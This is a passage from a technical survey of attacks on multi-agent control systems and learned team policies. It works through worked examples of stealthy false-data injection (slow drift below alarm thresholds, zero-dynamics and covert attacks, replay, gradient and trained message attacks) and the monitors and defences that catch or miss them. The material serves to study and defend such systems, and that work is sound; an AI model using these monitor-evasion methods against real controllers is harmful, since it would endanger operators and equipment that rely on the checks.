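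Under plain averaging, a residual test would immediately expose the adversary in the four-agent team. Each normal agent receives every agent's report, so if it knows the rule and the network, it can calculate that the fourth agent should move from 50 to 21.5. The fourth agent reports 50 again, which leaves a residual of 28.5.

The same test cannot expose an agent that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) defines misbehaviour as undetectable by a given agent if some set of honest starting values would have given that agent exactly the same data. Any false starting value that an honest agent could have had meets this definition. The lie shifts the final agreed value by a constant amount, and the normal agents can detect it only if they know beforehand which starting values are plausible.

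### A lie that grows by 0.4 metres a step

Suppose a monitor checks one robot's reported position. It predicts each new position by adding the expected movement to the previous report, and raises an alarm if the residual, the distance between the new report and this prediction, is more than 0.5 metres. The robot is compromised and adds another 0.4 metres of error in the same direction at each step. The residual is always 0.4 metres, so the monitor never raises an alarm. After 100 steps the reported position is 40 metres from the true one, and the error can keep growing.

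The monitor fails because it uses each false report as the starting point for its next prediction. As a result, it limits how fast the error in the reports can grow but doesn't limit the total error.

A monitor that adds up residuals over time does better. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, one of several that Anand and colleagues list, subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and raises an alarm when the running total reaches a threshold. With an allowance of 0.1 metres a step and a threshold of 3 metres, the total grows by 0.3 metres a step and triggers the alarm at step 10, when the lie has reached 4 metres. An adversary that increases the lie more slowly could still reach almost 13 metres in 100 steps, because the allowance permits 10 metres and the threshold permits just under 3 more.

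Now suppose the robots travel in single file, and the one behind measures the distance to the suspect with a sensor accurate to 1 metre. The monitor raises an alarm if the reported position and the measured one differ by more than 1 metre. This caps the lie at about 1 metre, however slowly the adversary builds it up. The lie can briefly reach 2 metres when the measurement is wrong in the same direction, but the adversary can exploit this without risking an alarm only if it can read the measurement.

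In open space, one range measurement is not enough to verify a reported position, because the suspect can report any point on a circle around the measuring robot without changing the distance. If the two robots are 20 metres apart, the point on the far side of the circle is 40 metres from the suspect's true position. With both robots stationary, the suspect could shift its reported position there at 0.4 metres a step in just under 160 steps without triggering the range check or the original motion check. Measurements from teammates in other positions would expose the false report.

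### Stealth depends on what the monitor observes

A threat model therefore needs to specify the monitor before calling an attack stealthy. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) defines an attack on a network as stealthy if the signal at every node in a chosen set of monitored nodes stays within that node's limit. An attack can meet this definition even if it badly disturbs the rest of the network.

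Anand and colleagues give an example with seven connected water tanks. The operator wants to keep tank 6 at a set level but measures the level only in tank 1. An adversary that alters the pump commands keeps the signal from tank 1 below the alarm threshold while the level in tank 6 moves far from its target.

Additional measurements help detect false reports, even if they come from the same machine. An electric motor can produce only a limited torque at any given speed. An adversary that falsifies only the speed reading may report a combination that the motor cannot produce, so it has to falsify the torque as well. Similarly, a compromised robot that reports both position and speed has to make the two agree, but this is easy because it writes both reports.

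Studies of learned policies often define stealth differently, as a limit on how much the attacker may change each number. Andam and colleagues use such a limit and do not test their attacks against a monitor. A monitor that compared the agents' observations might detect the Align attack, because the attack makes each agent's observations hard to predict from its teammates'. A defender could train the same kind of network the attack uses and treat its prediction error as a residual.

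### What collusion adds

Attackers that know one another's plans can hide errors that would expose any of them acting alone. In one of Pasqualetti and colleagues' example networks, two agents add equal and opposite errors to their values. The errors cancel before they reach agent 6, so it receives nothing unusual. An agent that didn't know its partner's error could cancel it only by luck.

Pasqualetti and colleagues calculate how much more connectivity a team needs to withstand this. They compare malicious agents with faulty ones, which resemble the non-colluding agents described earlier. Both kinds send the same value to every neighbour. The network needs connectivity of at least 2k + 1 for every normal agent to identify k malicious agents, the same as for reaching agreement by broadcast. For k faulty agents, k + 1 is enough. These results hold for almost all choices of averaging weights.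 The normal agents in a network with connectivity 5, such as the two groups of four described earlier, could therefore identify two malicious agents or four faulty ones.

The exact identification method also requires every normal agent to know the whole network, and it involves heavy computation.

### The argument for assuming omniscience

LeBlanc and colleagues assume that the adversary knows everything, and Anand and colleagues note that much of the research on control systems also assumes it has full knowledge of the system. The case for this assumption rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

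One argument for assuming an omniscient adversary is that designers cannot predict what an adversary will find out. Someone may steal a robot and copy its software, or an employee may leak the network plan. Andam and colleagues object that a threat model becomes less plausible the more access it assumes, and that obtaining a policy's weights would already be a successful attack. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure how often attackers gain such access. The possibility of leaks is a good reason not to rely on a secret design, but it does not justify assuming full omniscience, because an adversary with the complete design may still be unable to read every agent's current state.

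Extra knowledge never makes an adversary weaker, because the adversary can ignore whatever it does not need. An omniscient adversary can therefore carry out every attack open to an ignorant one with the same means, so a guarantee that covers all the omniscient adversary's attacks also covers the ignorant one's. The guarantee may not hold if the ignorant adversary has greater means. For example, an ignorant adversary that controls F + 1 agents, or that can send different values to different neighbours, may defeat a team that is safe from F omniscient malicious agents.

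It also depends on having a guarantee. Most learned policies have no proof of robustness and have only been tested against particular attacks, and a policy that survives one white-box attack may still fail against a weaker attacker. Andam and colleagues used their white-box attack to choose the limits on changes, avoiding any limit at which random noise would do more harm than the attack. This precaution would be unnecessary if theirs were a true worst-case attack, which could never do less harm than noise. Their attack makes each agent less likely to take its preferred action, which is not always what hurts the team most.

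Even a valid guarantee may require more communication links than it is worth. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that identifying two malicious agents takes a connectivity of 5, compared with 3 for two faulty ones. A team of small robots with weak radios might not be able to maintain the extra links.

The assumption of an omniscient adversary is not always the reason a network needs so many links. As described earlier, an adversary can defeat W-MSR on an insufficiently robust network just by holding the right agents' values constant. It does not need to read anything during the attack, and an ignorant adversary could compromise the same agents by chance. A designer who assumed an ignorant adversary would therefore need an equally robust network to rule out failure, and could use fewer links only by accepting some probability of failure.

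Assuming omniscience can also hide which knowledge matters. A signed time stamp on every message would stop a replay attacker that has no signing key. Keeping the model secret would hinder a covert attacker but not a replay attacker. If the adversary is assumed to have everything, including access to all measurements and commands, no monitor can detect it and the analysis gives no reason to prefer one defence to another. Pasqualetti and colleagues' comparison has a milder form of this problem. Their malicious agents differ from their faulty ones in knowledge of the network, knowledge of states and ability to collude, so comparing the two bounds does not show which difference makes the extra links necessary.

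The assumption of full knowledge can be defended as a starting point. Anand and colleagues call it a useful worst-case benchmark while accepting that it may not reflect practice, and they review methods for adversaries with imperfect knowledge. An analyst can begin with an omniscient adversary, then remove one piece of knowledge at a time and check whether the attack still works. In the four-agent team under W-MSR, removing all knowledge of the other agents' values reduces the adversary's result only from 13.2 to 13, so encrypting those values would do little to protect the team.

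## False states against consensus and formation controllers

The false state an adversary chooses to send through a compromised agent determines whether the team stops at a wrong value, keeps moving or loses its shape, and how easily a monitor can detect the attack. The table lists the main families of false signal and illustrates them with the team of four, in which every agent hears the others and gives each value a weight of 1/4. Agent 4 is compromised, and x_4[t] is its true state at step t.

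| False signal | What agent 4 reports | Knowledge needed | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | c | None | Rule check |
| Constant offset | x_4[t] + d | Its own state | Rule check, independent measurement |
| Slow drift | A value that departs a little further from the rule at each step | The alarm threshold | Running total of residuals, independent measurement |
| Random or oscillating | x_4[t] + e[t] | The noise level, if it is to hide | Residuals that are too large or show a pattern |
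| Different values to different neighbours | x_4[t] + d_j to agent j | None, but it needs separate links | Neighbours comparing what they received |
| Replay | x_4[t − T] | None, but it needs a recording | Time stamps, a secret test signal |
| Multiplicative | q × x_4[t] | Its own state | Rule check, independent measurement |
| Zero-dynamics | Values of the form gν^t, which cancel at the monitored agents | An exact model | More monitored agents, a change of links |
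| Covert | Its true state minus the predicted effect of its interference | An exact model | A sensor outside its control, a change of links |

The "rule check" is the residual test described earlier, using the averaging rule to predict an honest agent's next report. The check is harder in a sparser network, where an agent may not receive everything its neighbour receives.

### A constant value and a constant offset

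If one agent always reports 50, an unprotected team converges to 50. The false report has less effect as the other agents approach that value, so the adversary has to report an extreme value to move the team far. A value close to the honest consensus does less harm, but it can still expose the agent. In a five-agent example in *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (2021), the attacked agent shares a constant value very close to the consensus, and its neighbours still reduce its reputation to zero.

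A constant offset has no such resting point. Suppose agent 4 updates honestly, using its true state and the others' reports, but always reports its state plus d. Each of the other three then computes an average that is too high by d/4, while agent 4 computes the correct one. The sum of the four true values rises by 3d/4 at every step, so the team's average rises by 3d/16. With d = 8 this is 1.5 per step:

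| Step | Normal agents | Agent 4, true | Agent 4, reported | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 27 |
| 100 | 162.5 | 160.5 | 168.5 | 162 |

The normal agents share one value, and agent 4 stays 2 below them, or d/4 in general. The team stays close together but drifts without limit. Vehicles in a formation would nearly keep their shape as they drifted across the map. Even a small lie causes this drift, because the false report keeps moving ahead of the normal agents and they never catch up. A leader or a landmark that fixes the team's position would stop the drift.

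The rule check exposes this attack easily. After step 0, it predicts a report of 14, the average of 10, 12, 14 and 20, but agent 4 reports 20. The residual is 6 and stays there at every later step.

The outcome is different if agent 4 also steers by the false value, as it would if an adversary had spoofed its position sensor. Agent 4 then corrects for an error it does not have and settles at a true value of 6 while reporting 14. The other three agents settle at 14. The true average is still 12. The rule check finds nothing, because agent 4's reports are identical to those of an honest agent that started at 20.

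Mustafa and Modares (2018), in *Attack Analysis and Resilient Control Design for Discrete-time Distributed Multi-agent Systems*, give a general account of when a false signal makes a team run away. They compare the signal with how an agent behaves when left alone. An agent under the averaging rule keeps its value if it hears nobody, so a constant signal matches its natural behaviour. They prove that a matching signal destabilises the whole network if the following sum is not zero:

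S = sum of p_j f_j, taken over all agents j.

Here f_j is the disturbance that the attack adds to agent j's update, and p_j is the share of agent j's starting value in the final agreement. In the first version of the example, each p_j is 1/4 and three agents receive a disturbance of d/4, so the drift per step is S = 3d/16. In the second version, agent 4's own update also receives −3d/4, which makes S zero.

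Mustafa and Modares describe a non-zero S as the result of attacking a root node, an agent with paths to all the others. But their formula implies that if an agent's sensor is deceived, and the agent and its neighbours all use the same false reading, S is zero in any network, wherever the agent is. A runaway therefore requires an agent that reports one value and steers by another, or direct interference with an agent's motion.

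An attack on an agent that cannot reach the whole team does more limited damage, but the affected agents can find it hard to detect. In a simulation in *Attack Analysis for Distributed Control Systems* (2017), an attack on agent 2 pulled agents 2, 4 and 6 off the desired trajectory. Agents 4 and 6 still ended in agreement with their neighbours' reports, and only agent 2 had a lasting disagreement with its neighbours.

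### Patel and Raj's pentagon

Patel and Raj (2025), in *Second Order State Hallucinations for Adversarial Attack Mitigation in Formation Control*, simulated a constant offset against a small formation. Five agents, all hearing one another, try to form a pentagon whose corners are 1 unit from its centre. At each step, every agent moves by 0.05 times the sum of its spacing errors. Agent 2 moves by the same rule but broadcasts its position shifted by (3, 3). Patel and Raj ran 30 trials from random starting positions and compared three defences:

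- Huber weights, which cap the pull of a report that is far out of line.
- W-MSR with F = 1.
- Their own method, which replaces the suspect report with a predicted substitute.

| Defence | Steady error | Steps to fall to 1% of the starting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | Never |
| Huber weights | 0.125 | 16 |
| Predicted substitute | About 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| W-MSR | About 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 20 |

The substitute gave the fastest recovery and W-MSR the smallest final error. But the error measures only the spacing between agents, not the movement of the whole formation. The update rule implies that the unprotected pentagon also drifts by 0.12 units in each coordinate at every step. Over 200 steps it would travel about 24 units in each direction, many times its own size. The team with Huber weights also drifts, at about 0.05 units a step, because the cap limits the false pull without removing it.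 With W-MSR the formation does not drift once it has formed, because each honest agent discards the false report.

The result for the substitute is less informative than it looks, because the simulation computes the substitute from x_2, agent 2's true position, which the neighbours would not have. The neighbours replace agent 2's broadcast with 0.3 × x_2 plus a small correction that also depends on x_2. But they receive only x_2 + (3, 3), and they could recover x_2 only if they knew the offset, in which case they would not need a substitute. Patel and Raj's detection scheme has agents predict one another's states from a model, and a substitute could use those predictions, but the simulated formula does not.

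The formula also moves the team to a place that nobody chose. If we ignore the small correction, reporting 0.3 × x_2 understates x_2 by 70%, which is harmless only when x_2 is zero. The pentagon therefore slides until agent 2 is at the origin, wherever the team started, even though the spacing error becomes tiny, as in the table. The description of the simulation also mentions no delay while agents detect the attack, which would matter for a claim about fast recovery. Patel and Raj acknowledge that their method assumes only a few compromised agents, needs careful tuning of its alarm threshold and has not been tested against coordinated attacks.

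### Slow drift and bias injection

The rule check catches an offset of 8 because the residual is large. An adversary that knows the threshold can stay below it. *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) models a malicious agent as one that follows the averaging rule but adds an input of its own:

x_4[t+1] = average of the four current values + u[t].

The input u[t] is the residual that the rule check tests. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and agent 4 adds 0.4 at every step, no agent raises an alarm, and the team's average rises by 0.1 per step, or 10 after 100 steps. This is the drifting position report from the discussion of residuals, but here the rest of the team follows the drift. The same input has less effect in a larger team whose agents all hear one another, because the average of n agents rises by 0.4/n per step.

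Teixeira and colleagues study a version that stops growing. In a bias injection attack, the false signal a approaches a chosen final value a* gradually:

a[t+1] = β a[t] + (1 − β) a*, with β between 0 and 1.

A β close to 1 introduces the bias so gradually that the residual stays low at the start of the attack. The adversary needs to know only how a constant bias eventually affects the process and the residual, which requires much less knowledge than a full model. It then picks the bias that does the most damage while keeping the residual just below the threshold.

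They tested this on four connected water tanks with β = 0.95, corrupting one pump command and one level reading. One tank overflowed about 155 seconds after the attack began. The adversary then withdrew the bias, the system returned to its normal level, and the monitor never raised an alarm. The test involved only a single controller, but it showed on real equipment that a bias can do physical damage without exceeding the threshold.

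### Random and oscillating values

If the offset in the four-agent team alternates between +8 and −8, the average alternately rises and falls by 1.5, so the team oscillates without net movement. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) simulates a more disruptive version, in which the false signal is a chirp, an oscillation whose frequency changes over time. The adversary adds the chirp to the position that the second of four robots receives from the first. The second robot leaves its path, and the third and fourth follow it off course because they rely on its position.

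Random offsets can do lasting harm even if they average zero. Mustafa and Modares class random signals among those that shift a team without destabilising it. In the four-agent team, however, each offset permanently moves the average by 3/16 of the offset's size. Independent offsets with a standard deviation of 8 therefore produce a random walk, whose typical distance from the start is 15 after 100 steps and grows with the square root of time. A constant offset of 8 moves the team 150 in the same period, so randomness makes the attack much weaker but does not bound the drift.

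*Detection and Inference of Randomness-based Behavior for Resilient Multi-vehicle Coordinated Operations* (2021) considers an attacker that intercepts a vehicle's broadcasts and alters them by amounts small enough to hide within the normal noise. The altered data can include the vehicle's state, the obstacles it has detected and its list of neighbours. Normal noise averages out, so an attacker who wants to move the vehicles in a particular direction has to leave some pattern in the residuals, which a monitor can look for over many steps.

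An adversary can replace the true state entirely instead of adding to it. *Assessing the impact of Byzantine attacks on coupled phase oscillators* (2023) replaces one oscillator's state with an arbitrary signal f(t) and calculates how far the others fall out of step. Despite the paper's title, the oscillator is malicious rather than Byzantine under this report's definitions if its neighbours all receive the same signal.

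### Different values to different neighbours

A Byzantine agent can choose a separate offset d_j for each neighbour j. The team's average then rises by the sum of the d_j divided by 16, and each normal agent j settles d_j/4 away from agent 4. With offsets of +8, 0 and −8, the sum is zero, so the average stays the same but the agents never agree. If the average is 12, the normal agents settle at 14, 12 and 10. In a formation, the adversary could use such offsets to stretch or squeeze the shape while holding it in place.

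As with the generals, the normal agents can expose this by comparing signed copies of agent 4's report.

### Replay of old reports

The effect of a replay depends on what the team was doing when the adversary made the recording. If the team had already settled on the value 12, last minute's report is also 12, so replaying it changes nothing. In a moving convoy, a replay offsets the reported position. A vehicle travelling at a steady 20 metres per second that replays its positions from 2 seconds ago reports itself 40 metres behind its true position.

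The start of such a replay is easy to spot because the reported position jumps back by 40 metres. *Finite-Time Resilient Formation Control with Bounded Inputs* (2018) points out that honest agents with continuous motion never produce jumps, so a jump in a transmitted signal can expose its sender. If the system has settled, however, a replay causes no jump. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) proves that for a noise-free linear system that has been running for a long time, the residual stays at exactly zero throughout a replay.

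The damage in that case comes from what the replay conceals. In another of Teixeira and colleagues' experiments, the adversary replayed old readings from one sensor, then opened a tap and emptied a tank over about 80 seconds. The adversary continued the replay for another 100 seconds while the water returned to its normal level. The residual stayed below the threshold throughout.

A defender can check for replayed measurements with signed time stamps or with a watermark, a small secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands. A recording shows the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that researchers adopted watermarks for linear systems because a residual test alone can miss a replay, and considers the same problem in nonlinear systems. Both checks are weaker against a compromised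 agent, which can put a fresh time stamp on an old value and, if it receives the watermarked commands, include their expected effect in its report.

### Multiplicative corruption

Multiplying a report by a fixed factor creates an offset that grows with the value. Suppose agent 4 in the four-agent team updates honestly but reports 10% more than its true value. The false excess grows as the team's values rise, so the values eventually grow by about 1.8% per step, doubling about every 38 steps. If agent 4 reports 10% less, the values shrink towards zero, halving about every 36 steps. For positions, zero is the origin the designers chose, so the same attack can be severe or negligible depending on how far from it the team is working.

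*Maneuvering and robustness issues in undirected displacement-consensus-based formation control* (2020) studies two neighbours that measure the displacement between them on different scales. It treats this as a sensor fault, but an adversary could produce the same error. Suppose two robots in a line should be 10 metres apart, each corrects half of the error it measures, and the front one overestimates the gap by 10%. The gap settles at about 9.5 metres, and both robots keep moving backwards by about 0.24 metres at every step.

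*Resilient Time-Varying Formation Tracking for Mobile Robot Networks under Deception Attacks* (2021) compares constant and multiplicative attacks on the positions of robots whose formation changes over time. A constant bias lowers a measure of formation quality to a steady level. When the attack has a multiplicative part, the loss varies with the formation and the desired path. In both cases, a monitor that checks only one moment could be badly wrong about the attack.

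### Agents with position and velocity

Control engineers call an agent second-order if it has a position x_i and a velocity v_i and its controller sets its acceleration. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Stealthy Attack Detection in Multi-Agent Control Systems*, use the following rule:

acceleration of i = −γ v_i − α × sum of (x_i − x_j), taken over the neighbours j.

The first term brakes the agent, and the second pulls it towards its neighbours. Suppose again that agent 4 in a team of four follows the rule but reports its position plus d. The false report adds αd to the acceleration of each of the other three. Braking eventually balances this, and the team travels at a steady speed of 3αd/(4γ). With d = 8 metres, α = 0.1 per second squared and γ = 1 per second, the speed is 0.6 metres per second. The normal agents again stay d/4, or 2 metres, ahead of agent 4.

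A team that has to keep moving cannot brake to a standstill, so its members usually match one another's velocities. The braking terms then cancel across the team, so nothing balances the false pull, and the same 8-metre lie makes the team accelerate at 0.6 m/s². A false velocity can also push the team under velocity matching, but it has no direct effect under Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani's rule, because those agents do not use their neighbours' velocities.

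### Zero-dynamics attacks

In a zero-dynamics attack, the adversary chooses the compromised agents' behaviour so that disturbances cancel at the agents a monitor observes while growing elsewhere. The observed agents report truthfully, and the attack never changes the values they report.

Consider three agents with unequal weights. Agent 1 gives a weight of 0.3 to its own value, 0.6 to agent 2's and 0.1 to agent 3's. Agent 2 gives 0.2 to agent 1's value, 0.4 to its own and 0.4 to agent 3's. Agent 3 is compromised, and the monitor reads only agent 1. Suppose agent 1 is at 12 and agent 2 is at 12 + z, where z is a small error. If agent 3 reports 12 − 6z, agent 1's disturbance is 0.6z − 0.6z = 0, so it stays at 12. Agent 2's error becomes 0.4z − 2.4z = −2z. If agent 3 applies the same rule to each new error, agent 2's error doubles in size and changes sign at every step.

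If z starts at 0.01, then after ten steps agent 2 is at 22.24, agent 3 reports −49.44, and agent 1 has not moved. An adversary that knows the weights and the first error can calculate the sequence in advance, without reading any data during the attack. In Teixeira and colleagues' formula a[t] = gν^t, the growth factor ν is −2 here. If ν were between −1 and 1, the attack would shrink toward zero, so not every system is vulnerable to serious damage.

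For second-order agents, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani write the injected signal as u_0 e^(λt). Positions and velocities then gain a disturbance that grows at the same rate but is zero in the components the monitor measures. In all these cases the adversary needs an exact model and the right starting disturbance. A mismatch when the attack begins can show up in the residual.

Physical limits can also expose a disguised attack. In Teixeira and colleagues' tank experiment, an attack on both pumps emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. The residual crossed the alarm threshold only after the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, because the system then no longer matched the adversary's model.

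### Covert attacks and changing the network

The covert attack described earlier also works against a team. In Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani's version, the attacker runs its own copy of the team's model, which starts from zero and takes only the attacker's interference as input. The attacker then subtracts the predicted effect of that interference from each monitored value. Unlike a zero-dynamics attacker, this attacker has to falsify any monitored report that its interference affects.

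Both attacks work only if the attacker's model of the system is correct, so a defender can expose them by changing the system. In the three-agent example, suppose agent 1 stops using agent 3's reports and shifts that weight to its own value. Agent 2's error then no longer cancels, and if the switch happens after step 5, when that error is 0.32, agent 1 moves by about 0.19 at the next step. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani have local monitors trigger such switches after detecting an attack, so that a central monitor can detect it too. They assume the adversary knows the original network perfectly but not when the links will change.

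Mao, Akyol and Zhang (2019), in *Novel Defense Strategy Against Zero-Dynamics Attack in Multi-Agent Systems*, also switch links in a second-order team. When there is no attack, their monitor can track the team from one agent's output. To detect a zero-dynamics attack, the defender does not need to know when it began or which agents are misbehaving. Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Stealthy Attack and Defense Strategies for Networked Control Systems*, describe two ways an informed adversary can adapt. It can pause the attack before a switch and resume with an updated model, or tamper with the links at the moment of switching so that the original attack still works. The defence depends at least partly on the adversary not knowing the switching schedule, so detection needs stronger conditions under a threat model where the adversary knows it.

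### Withholding a state

A denial-of-service attack blocks reports rather than falsifying them. The attacker needs neither a model of the system nor a recording of past reports. The receiver can easily notice that messages are missing, but may attribute the loss to a poor connection.

A missing report can become a false one if the receiver keeps using the last value that arrived, as digital controllers often do. Teixeira and colleagues assume that it does, which lets them model the attack as a form of false data. In the earlier example of a crashed agent, the fourth agent sent 50 once and went silent, and the other three stayed at 21.5 because they averaged only among themselves. If they had kept using its last report, they would have drifted to 50. An attacker that blocks every report after the first can therefore get the same result as a constant-value attack without falsifying any reports.

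The attacker has to block nearly every message for this to work, since each one that gets through corrects the old value. In Teixeira and colleagues' experiment, the attacker blocked each message from two sensors with 90% probability. The controller used the last values it had received, and the water levels hardly changed.

A false signal can also stop an agent from transmitting. Some agents save power by transmitting only when their value has changed enough since the last message. *Performance Analysis of Event-Triggered Consensus Control for Multi-agent Systems under Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2022) simulates a replay attack on the sensors of one of eight such agents. The attacked agent stops transmitting, and the network splits into two groups.

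### When every agent is under attack

All these examples leave some agents untouched, and W-MSR depends on a bound on how many are not. Yu, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Distributed Adaptive Resilient Consensus Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Multiagent Systems*, drop that assumption. They study second-order agents with partly unknown nonlinear dynamics, and the adversary attacks the internal links of every agent. It multiplies three signals by factors that can change over time:

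- the output, such as a position, on its way from the sensor to the controller;
- the second state, such as a velocity, on the same route;
- the command on its way from the controller to the actuator.

A negative factor reverses a signal, so a command to slow down could arrive as a command to speed up. Yu and colleagues' controller alternates between both directions with increasing strength until one stabilises the agent. They prove that all signals stay bounded and that the agents' true outputs end up close to one another.

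A bound such as F-total would be no use for this team, because the attack affects every agent. The result shows that agents can reach agreement without a clean majority, but it relies on other assumptions. The factors must stay within fixed limits and never reach zero. The output factor must be the same for every agent, which Yu and colleagues justify by arguing that outputs are more exposed and easier to alter uniformly. Most importantly, the agents exchange a separate reference value that the adversary does not tamper with. They first agree on a reference s_0, and each then steers its measured output to it.

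The adversary can still control the value on which the agents agree. If it multiplies every output by a factor q, an agent whose measured output is s_0 has a true output of s_0/q. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, q varies between −0.8 and −1.2. With a reference of 6, the true outputs would move together between −7.5 and −5, with the opposite sign to the reference. If the factors differed between agents, the same reasoning suggests that the true outputs would not agree. For example, agents with factors of 1 and 1.2 would settle at 6 and 5.

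An exchange free of false data may be the hardest condition to guarantee. *Mitigation and Resiliency of Multi-Agent Systems Subject to Malicious Cyber Attacks* (2020) assumes that an adversary who finds a weakness in one of an agent's links can attack all its incoming links, so that the agent receives only false data. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) considers a network of sensors that estimate the state of the same process, with every link under attack. Each sensor can then check incoming data only against its own measurements. An attack can make a sensor's error grow without limit and without raising an alarm if the sensor cannot measure the whole state itself and the process meets one further algebraic condition.

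## False messages against learned policies

The numbers in a learned message have no agreed meaning, so a monitor cannot check them against the laws of motion or a sensor reading, as it can with a reported position or speed. A monitor with the sender's policy and observations could work out what the sender should have sent, but the other agents usually lack those observations.

A learned policy often chooses between separate actions, such as braking and driving on. Near the point where the policy switches from one action to the other, a tiny change in a message can change which one it chooses.

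An adversary can exploit a learned policy by using the policy's gradients to calculate a harmful change to a message, or by training a network to write harmful messages. It can also leave the messages unchanged and mislead the team through the compromised agent's behaviour.

### Calculating a harmful change

Suppose a vehicle receives the message (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1). It multiplies the four numbers by 3, −2, 1 and −4 and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.8. It brakes if the score is negative and otherwise drives on. An attacker that can change each number by at most 0.1 lowers the numbers with positive multipliers and raises the others. The message becomes (0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.2), the score falls to −0.2, and the vehicle brakes. If each number instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would make the vehicle brake.

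A neural network has no fixed multipliers, but the gradient plays the same role for small changes. A typical attack works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the receiver's policy on the true message and notes the preferred action.
2. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect the probability of that action.
3. It moves every number a short step in the direction that makes the action less likely.
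4. If the total change exceeds the size limit, it scales or clips the change back to the limit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, because the gradient changes as the message changes.

The fast gradient sign method alters a message in one large step, while projected gradient descent uses several small steps. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used both in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. They attacked messages whose numbers lie between −1 and 1, using a single step of 1 for the first method and five steps of 0.3 for the second.

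*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this family of attacks to the inputs of several compromised agents at once, searching for the changes that move their actions furthest from the original ones. The published procedure starts with no change, where the distance between the actions and its gradient are both zero, so an attacker who followed the steps literally would never change the inputs. Starting with a small random change solves the problem.

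The limit on the size of changes to a message comes from research on images, where a small change is one a person would not see. People don't look at learned messages, and a compromised agent can send any number, so a limit makes sense only if something checks the messages for unusual values. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, object that size limits exclude realistic attacks such as replacing one word in a sentence, which can be a large numerical change.

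Gradient attacks also target only the current step, and the action they cause may be nearly as good as the preferred one. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that simulated soldiers behaved chaotically when their observations were attacked this way, but some of their actions still worked.

### Training a network to write false messages

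Reinforcement learning lets an attacker plan for a whole episode. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained teams normally, then picked one agent at random to be malicious. That agent kept its original policies for acting and for composing messages. An extra network used the agent's history, received messages and outgoing message to produce a change to add to the outgoing message. Training rewarded the network for lowering the team's reward and penalised it for moving far from the original message.

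This is a black-box attack, but it needs many practice episodes with the team, and a measure of the team's reward in each.

Xue and colleagues attacked teams trained with three communication methods, CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ. With CommNet, three predators hunted six prey on a 7 × 7 grid, and catching one took at least two predators acting together. The attack cut the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. Early in training, when the false messages were little more than random noise, they did no visible harm. With TarMAC, the task was to get cars across road junctions. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% with up to five cars, and from 94.9% to 88.8% (plus or minus about 7 points) with up to twenty. NDQ teams won far fewer simulated StarCraft battles when attacked.

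An attacker can learn to falsify messages without practice episodes if it can eavesdrop. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied a link attacker that alters 16-bit messages. It records what the robots observe, send and do, and trains a substitute policy to imitate each robot. It cannot see the team's reward, so it assumes that the robots' usual actions are good for them and counts a departure from those actions as a success. It then uses only the recorded data to train a network that chooses which bits to flip, with a penalty for each flip.

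Wu and colleagues compared the trained attacker with one that flipped the same number of bits at random. In a game where predators also had some sight of the prey, random flips had little effect however many there were, while the trained attacker still did harm. In another game, where the capturing robots could see nobody and relied on messages, the trained attacker prevented up to 4.6 captures per flipped bit, compared with about 1 for random flips. The trained attacker also did more harm than random flipping in tests on physical robots. Wu and colleagues report that it reduced reward by 201% more, but percentages above 100 are hard to interpret for a reward that can be negative.

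This black-box attacker knows no weights and no rewards, but it reads every robot's observations and messages.

### Misleading teammates through behaviour

A compromised agent can mislead its teammates without sending a false message, because they also respond to its actions. A range sensor would confirm its position, since the agent really is where it appears to be. But its teammates' policies were trained with a partner that behaves normally, so if it does something that never occurred in training, their networks receive unfamiliar inputs and may output poor actions.

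*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early two-stage attack. The attacker first trains a policy for one agent that minimises the team's total reward, because always choosing the action with the lowest estimated team value did only limited damage. The attacker then alters that agent's observations just enough to make its unmodified policy take the harmful actions. Small changes to the observations cannot produce some harmful actions, so a variant of the method discourages the trained policy from relying on those actions. An adversary that fully controls the agent can skip the second stage.

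*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes battles in which the compromised agent hid behind its team while the others attacked as usual. Its behaviour changed its teammates' decisions, and they lost. Once they were all dead, it walked forward and was killed.

In experiments from 2022, an attacker controlled one agent's actions to try to push its teammates' networks outside their normal range of activity. The experiments covered four attack strategies, three environments and two standard training methods, MADDPG and QMIX, and included attackers with and without knowledge of the policies' internals. The attacks reduced the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%.

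Part of such a loss may arise because an agent that hides also stops contributing, which alone might reduce a three-agent team's reward by a third. To isolate the harm from misled teammates, an experimenter has to compare the attack with an agent that does nothing, much as Blumenkamp and Prorok compared their self-interested agent with a silent version of itself.

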